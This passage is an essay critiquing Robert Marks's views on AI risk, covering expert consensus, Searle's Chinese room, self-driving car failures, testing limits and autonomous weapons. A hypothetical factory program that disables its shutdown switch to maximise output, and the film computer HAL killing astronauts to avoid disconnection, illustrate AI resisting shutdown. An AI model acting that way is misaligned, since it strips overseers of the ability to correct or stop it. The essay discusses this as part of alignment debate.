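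The objection fails altogether against AI researchers who share the worry. Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the method that engineers use to train neural networks, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with him. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and had been warning about machines with badly chosen goals for years before Marks's book came out. Yann LeCun, who shared that award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fears are overblown, so credentials can't settle the question.

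Marks has another filter for cases where the experts agree. He quotes the novelist Michael Crichton, who called the claim of consensus "the first refuge of scoundrels", and recalls a 1970 claim that demographers almost unanimously expected famine across most of the world by 2000. He accepts consensus where much evidence has accumulated, as with tobacco and cancer, but thinks AI is too young a field for that. This is reasonable up to a point, and there is no consensus on AI doom anyway. Together, though, the two filters leave little room for any warning, because they let Marks dismiss outsiders for leaving their silo and specialists for merely agreeing with each other.

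### Marks's own forecasts

Marks has at least tried to follow his own rules. In about 2018 he bet someone a cup of coffee that engineers wouldn't perfect "level five" self-driving cars within five years. Such a car could drive itself anywhere, including on the single-lane mountain roads of West Virginia. He was winning when the book went to press, and he should have won, because the driverless taxis of 2023 worked only in limited areas.

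Marks lost the other bet, that McDonald's touchscreen ordering kiosks wouldn't last. He thought they were slow and annoying, and an employee whose job was to teach people to use them had told him that everybody agreed. For a while he hoped that a report of fecal bacteria on the screens might get rid of them, but by the time he wrote the book, he conceded that they were there to stay. He had good evidence that customers disliked the kiosks, but he wrongly concluded that they wouldn't spread.

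In 1988, Marks and a colleague, Les Atlas, told a university magazine that they were using neural networks to recognize speech and planned to have a demonstration system in two years. Marks now presents this as an example of his own hype. He writes that their research was "not even in the right direction", because commercial speech recognition relies on a different method, hidden Markov models. That was out of date by 2022, because neural networks had taken over speech recognition during the previous decade. Marks took the failure as a lesson in the limits of AI, when his idea was right but about 25 years too early.

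### Nick Bostrom

Marks gives less attention to Bostrom, a philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make the subject respectable. He describes Bostrom's view mainly through a reviewer, who reports that Bostrom thinks AI might be more dangerous than any previous technology, including nuclear weapons. Marks objects to the materialism underlying this view. In his reconstruction, materialists reason that people innovate, that people are only arrangements of atoms, and that computers can therefore replicate human innovation. If materialism is false, that conclusion has no support.

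Some people do reason that way, but Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he leaves open whether it would be conscious. I. J. Good also defined his ultraintelligent machine by its results, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes. A dualist who believes that God gives every person an immaterial soul can consistently expect a soulless machine to get better results than people, as chess programs already do at chess.

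Materialists don't have to believe in the intelligence explosion either. Searle wrote in his review of Kurzweil that the brain is a machine, "a biological machine to be sure", but still denied that running a program could produce a mind. Penrose looks to physics to explain what computers lack. Marks uses both men's arguments against AI, though both reject his kind of dualism.

### Yuval Noah Harari

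Marks begins his chapter on the AI Church with Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Homo Deus*. Marks presents the book as a statement of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to improve human beings until they live for a very long time or forever. The title means "god man", the supposed next step in our evolution.

Harari does describe that ambition, but he is an odd example of a believer in it. He too treats faith in data as a new religion, which he calls Dataism, and he ends the book by asking whether organisms are just algorithms. One of its main themes is that intelligence is separating from consciousness, because machines that feel nothing are learning to do what only conscious beings used to do. Marks would agree that machines feel nothing. In 2023 Harari also warned that AI is an "alien species" that could bring about humanity's extinction, Fortune (2023) reported.

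Marks and Harari do disagree about who will be in control. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari calls AI an alien agent and denies that it is a tool, while Marks insists that it is one. Marks and the philosopher Jay Richards discussed the point on a podcast about an article Harari had written for *The Atlantic*. According to the summary in Mind Matters' *The End of Human Drama*, they thought Harari overestimated information-processing systems and underestimated people's ability to govern what they make. Mind Matters, the center's website, published another response to Harari in January 2026. *Harari, Humans, Algorithms, and AI* objected to "startling claims" in his talk at Davos and introduced him as a "famed technologist".

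### George Dvorsky, and whether danger needs a mind

Marks is harshest about George Dvorsky, a transhumanist writer who published an article on how a superintelligence might destroy humanity. In his 2021 Mind Matters reply, *Chicken Little AI Dystopians*, Marks called the article one of the most irresponsible pieces about AI he had read in five years and compared its thesis to the claim that the earth is flat. He argued that dynamite and alternating current also frightened people until engineers developed safeguards, such as the breaker that trips if you stick a fork in a socket.

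Marks thinks AI doesn't look for ways around safeguards, just as electricity doesn't look for a way around a circuit breaker. He accepts that AI may do unforeseen things, but never because of "resident intelligence or intent". He supports this with Penrose's arguments, the Lovelace test and Searle's Chinese room.

In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols with other symbols. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass out good answers without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand anything either. In his review of Kurzweil, Searle adapts the story to chess. The man receives symbols that mean nothing to him, looks up what to do, and passes back more symbols. He doesn't know he is playing chess, but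 Searle adds that with a skillfully written rule book "he will win chess games".

His opponent still loses, and Searle himself accepts this. For the sake of argument, he grants all of Kurzweil's predictions about what computers will be able to do, and says they have no bearing on consciousness. He also separates two meanings of "intelligence". In the first, only something with a mental life can be intelligent. In the second, a machine is more intelligent than a person if it produces better results. Warnings about dangerous AI need only the second meaning, which Searle calls metaphorical but perfectly legitimate.

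Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows how a machine can pursue a goal without wanting anything. It examined 200 million positions a second, gave each final position a score, and chose the move that led to the best score it could expect. When Kasparov blocked one line of attack, the same procedure found another. The same procedure could also be used with a score that stands for something harmful.

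Suppose a program runs a factory that makes one machine part a day, and it scores plans by the expected number of parts made in 100 days. There is a 20% chance that the engineers will switch the program off after day 50. Leaving the switch alone scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 parts. Spending the first day disabling the switch scores 99, so the program chooses that plan. The choice doesn't depend on any fear of death or feelings about the engineers. With the other numbers unchanged, disabling the switch scores higher whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 2%.

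The program does need access to the switch and the ability to predict correctly what disabling it would do. Marks could answer that a programmer gave the program that access and wrote the score. That is true, and in his swarm simulation the dweebs could do only what the code allowed, but the strategy the search found still surprised him. An AI agent that can write and run its own code has far more possible actions, and nobody has reviewed them all.

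Marks might also say that a machine without understanding would make mistakes as soon as it faced an unfamiliar situation, and so could never carry out a long and harmful plan. This is a better argument, but it makes understanding testable. Kurzweil made this point against Searle in 1999, when he wrote that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine with no real grasp of language. If understanding affects what a machine can do, a machine without it should fail in ways that engineers can observe, and they can track whether those failures become rarer. Otherwise, a machine without understanding could be just as dangerous as one with it.

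## Which dangers of AI does Marks take seriously?

Marks doesn't think AI is safe. He opens the ethics chapter of his book with self-driving cars that have killed people and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which suggested a dangerous stunt with a penny and an electric socket when a ten-year-old girl asked for a challenge. He always blames a person, but which person depends on what went wrong.

Marks holds engineers responsible when a product goes wrong. Their duty, which he calls design ethics, is to make a technology do what they designed it to do and no more. If the product works and someone uses it badly, the problem belongs to end-user ethics. Design ethics covers whether a missile hits the kind of target it was built for, and end-user ethics covers whether a commander should launch it. Marks wants to settle the first question in the laboratory and the second in politics. He approves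 of the IEEE's decision to drop a clause in its draft code of ethics against contributing to any technology that kills, which it made after members who worked for defense contractors protested.

Marks knows that engineers can't guarantee a design, so he borrows two standards of proof from law. For Alexa, a "preponderance of evidence" that it works is enough. It once failed for five minutes to play the Meat Loaf song he wanted, but it helps him more than it annoys him. Before he rides in a self-driving car, he wants to know "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it works as intended. He was once a reliability engineer for the US Navy and thinks AI designers can learn much from that field, but he leaves it to regulators to put numbers on the two standards.

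If human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its self-driving cars were safer. Drivers with the human rate would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving that far without a death. Marks (2020) accepts this kind of comparison in *The Case for Killer Robots*. He expects that self-driving cars will always kill some people, and thinks they might be adopted once they kill significantly fewer than human drivers do.

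### The contingency explosion

Marks thinks good design is difficult mainly because a complicated system can meet so many situations, which he calls contingencies. Suppose a car's behavior depends on yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether the road is wet and whether someone is crossing. Each new condition doubles the number of combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations and thirty give about a billion, which is too many for engineers to test.

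*Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) illustrates this with a washing machine. One sensor registers a light or heavy load and another registers mild or heavy dirt, so there are four contingencies. The machine can succeed or fail in each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of performance, only one of which is success in all four. With twenty such sensors, the number of patterns has more than 315,000 digits.

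They also count the possible color images of 100 by 100 pixels and get about 10²⁸⁸⁵⁴. They allow each pixel only 768 colors (256 × 3), but three color channels with 256 levels each give 256³, or almost 17 million, so the correct figure is about 10⁷²²⁴⁷. The error doesn't affect the argument, since both numbers are far larger than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe. Most such images are nonsense, and Haug told Marks in a conversation on Mind Matters that testing them all probably wouldn't be wise.

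The growth is exponential only in the worst case, when the right response to each sensor depends on all the others. If engineers can check each sensor separately, twenty sensors with two possible readings each give 40 cases instead of a million. Haug and colleagues give the example of Aegis, a US Navy combat system made up of loosely connected radars, missiles and other parts. Different surroundings still multiply the number of cases. In the ethics chapter of his book, Marks writes that contingencies grow exponentially, without limiting the claim to the worst case.

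A system with many contingencies also won't necessarily fail in many of them. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and engineers can prove that it handles all of them correctly without testing each one. Such a proof requires an exact definition of correct behavior, which nobody has for driving, let alone for answering any question a person might ask a chatbot. So the argument is strongest against very general systems, and the paper ends by warning that AGI would be especially hard to design for this reason. Marks prefers AI with narrow goals, but companies are trying to build general AI anyway. If he is right, they won't be able to test it thoroughly.

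### Uber, the Soviet satellites and HAL

In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her about six seconds before impact, but its software decided on emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before. The backup driver was looking down at a streaming video. Marks concludes that Uber applied design ethics successfully, because it expected surprises and put a person in the car to deal with them. He says the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver, not the AI.

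With Haug and Dembski, he had reached a much harsher verdict on the software. In their paper, they quote the board's finding that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. They call this an "overlooked known", a mistake that makes a designer cringe afterwards, because any expert on driving knows that cars meet pedestrians. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but the board also criticized Uber's safety procedures. The harsher verdict is better; Marks himself writes that a human overseer is part of the overall design, and a good design would allow for the fact that people stop watching a machine that usually works.

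His second example is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly suspected a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. Marks writes that the AI would have launched a nuclear counterstrike if it had been acting on its own. Oko could only raise the alarm, so someone would first have had to connect it to the Soviet missiles, but Marks is right that human doubt was a vital safeguard.

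This potential catastrophe did not require superintelligence. Oko was primitive by today's standards, and one mistake at the wrong moment was enough to create the danger. In his answer to Musk, Marks treats nuclear weapons and AI as competing candidates for the biggest threat, but in the Oko case they were parts of the same threat.

Marks also discusses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that tries to kill the astronauts because they are interfering with its mission. He denies that HAL went rogue. He blames its careless programmer, who didn't specify that people were more important than the mission, and says the designers should have included a human override. But an override helps only if the machine can't stop people from using it. In the film, HAL reads the astronauts' lips, learns that they plan to disconnect it, and kills to prevent them. The last survivor has to get back into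 the ship and disconnect it by hand.

### How this differs from the alignment problem

Researchers who worry about AI would call HAL misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its designers wanted. They call the task of preventing this the alignment problem, and Marks explains it well. He writes in *The Case for Killer Robots* that code does what you tell it, which may not be what you want. German U-boats fired torpedoes that steered toward engine noise, and a torpedo could turn around and blow up the U-boat that fired it. Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Marks imagines a robot that obeys this law by deflecting a police officer's stun gun, so that a mass shooter escapes.

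So the dispute is partly about words. Marks won't call HAL rogue because its behavior follows from its programming, but alignment researchers can agree with him about the cause and still fear the behavior.

They do disagree about what failures to expect. Marks's typical example of a failure is a self-driving car that mistakes a windblown plastic bag for a deer and swerves. Engineers correct the mistake, and the next unexpected failure is unrelated. A capable system with the wrong goal would fail in related ways, because its choices would keep serving that goal. It might also resist correction, as HAL does, if correction would interfere with the goal.

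The other disagreement is about how much control designers have. Marks writes that any moral judgment an AI makes will have been made beforehand and "written into the computer program by the writer of the code". He also says that properly applied design ethics can assure that killer robots will do what they are designed to do and no more. But engineers train a chatbot instead of writing its judgments into code. Their training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and then they have to find out how it behaves. In a small example Marks gives of what can go wrong, a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs had learned to detect snow, because there was snow in the pictures of wolves.

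Marks expects that engineers can often fix an unexpected contingency in the next version. With a trained model, though, they may fix only the cases they know about. In 2015 Google's image software labeled a picture of a black software developer as a gorilla. Marks offers this as a mistake that engineers can fix once they find it. But the fix he describes blocked gorillas and chimpanzees from the software's image recognition, which stopped the offensive label without making the network better at telling people from apes.

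Trained networks can also fail in ways that few people would think to test. Marks notes in *The Case for Killer Robots* that changing a single pixel of an image can sometimes fool a network.

His answer is to test complicated systems thoroughly in the real world. He thinks testing software with other software is a bad idea in serious applications. If the original programmers failed to anticipate something, he argues, the testing program will probably miss it too. That is a good reason not to rely on such tests alone, but an AI tester may try things that no person thought of.

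### Malware, bias and smart cities

Marks's examples of misuse start with malware, and he has been a victim himself. A friend emailed him a program that offered a free "cupholder" and then slid open his computer's DVD tray. He found it clever and forwarded it to other friends. The program destroyed his files and infected their computers, and one friend hasn't spoken to him since. He still insists that malware isn't always bad, because the Stuxnet worm slowed Iran's nuclear program, and he judges it by who uses it and why.

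Ransomware, which freezes a victim's computers until the victim pays, does more damage. Marks reports that it hit more than 140 local governments, police stations and hospitals in 2019 alone. People chose to do this harm, but AI that writes code can make such attacks easier. How much easier depends partly on what companies design their models to help with and who they let use them.

The division between design and use also causes problems when Marks discusses bias. In April 2023 he told a Fox podcast that the actual dangers come from bias that people program into AI, according to a summary in his letter to the IEEE society. In the book he argues that all software is biased, since a program has to favor some results over others to be useful. He imagines a hiring program that repeats the racism of the segregated South because it was trained on data from that period. He says its design ethics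 "were sound" and the problem was the data. But choosing the data is one of the main design decisions for a program that learns from data, so an engineer who trained a hiring program on those records would have designed it badly.

Marks worries at least as much about governments as about criminals. Smart cities collect data to manage traffic, utilities and policing, and he fears that officials will use it to watch everyone. A professor in Singapore once whispered to him that living there was like driving with a police car behind you, when you grip the wheel until your knuckles turn white even though you have done nothing wrong. Marks points to China's use of face recognition to monitor its citizens. He also objects to smaller intrusions, such as the Texas energy companies that remotely adjusted people's thermostats in the summer of 2021. But he likes the tornado warnings on his phone, and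 he welcomes pollution monitoring because it doesn't require data on individuals.

### The case for killer robots

Marks is much more willing to trust the American military with AI. In *The Case for Killer Robots*, he argues that the United States must develop autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person's approval. His reasons are that China, Russia and Iran are pursuing military AI and that treaties are useful only "among the honorable". He also says that better technology wins wars and that fear of it can prevent them. His uncle, a paratrooper, was going to jump into Japan with 24 pounds of explosives attached to each leg, but the atomic bomb ended the war first.

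Marks wants people to supervise weapons whenever possible, but he thinks this is sometimes impossible. Drones fighting in a swarm may have to react within milliseconds, an enemy may jam the radio, and radio signals barely travel underwater. A year earlier, Marks (2019) made a more cautious case for autonomous weapons in *Why we can’t just ban killer robots*. He compared them to nuclear warheads, which a country needs to counter its enemies but avoids using.

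RAND's *Killer Robots* (2016) described how the debate could look hopeless, because America seemed bound either to lose to an enemy that embraced full autonomy or to give up the human rights principles that guide its forces. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines with the power to take human lives "morally repugnant" and wants international law to ban them. Marks replies that the Second World War was repugnant too, and that squeamishness isn't an ethical argument.

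He also argues that accurate weapons spare civilians. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, introduced a podcast with him by pointing out that people commit war crimes and get stressed and tired, while robots "just follow their code". That is reassuring only if the code is right and the person giving the orders is decent, because a robot that follows its code won't refuse an unlawful order. Since Marks fears what governments can do with face recognition, he should also fear them having an army that never disobeys.

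His own example of Petrov raises the biggest difficulty, because Petrov had time to doubt the alarm. If both sides build weapons that react in milliseconds, nobody will have time to do what he did. Marks concedes that these weapons are harder to test than cars, because there are plenty of roads to practice on but few wars, and an enemy will look for situations the designers missed. His preference for narrow missions helps with this but doesn't solve everything, since a missile that homes in on radar would hit a radar on a hospital roof as reliably as one in a field.

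Marks goes too far when he says that lethal AI "cannot be banned". He notes in the same book that a treaty bans chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield, and that the major powers haven't used them against each other since the First World War, but he objects that rulers such as Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons anyway. Still, a ban that some countries break can save many lives. A better argument for Marks is that a ban on autonomy would be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. His case is strongest for defenses against incoming missiles, because a missile may hit before a person can decide how to respond.

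### His remedies

Marks would make companies responsible for what their AI does. He would also like a private nonprofit to test it, as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical products, and he hopes to avoid "a horde of bureaucrats snooping around in everybody's code". He has a point about the code, but a better reason than his is that inspectors can learn little from it about how a trained model will behave, and would learn more by testing the model.

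Liability works well for harms that are common and limited. A carmaker that has to pay for every death has a good reason to prevent the next one. But no company could pay for a nuclear war, and a company that would go bankrupt over a billion dollars of damage has no extra financial reason to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Even for ordinary accidents, how well liability works depends a lot on how courts treat the human in the loop. If they reasoned as Marks does about Uber, a company could put someone in the driver's seat, blame that person for looking away, and leave the software as it was.
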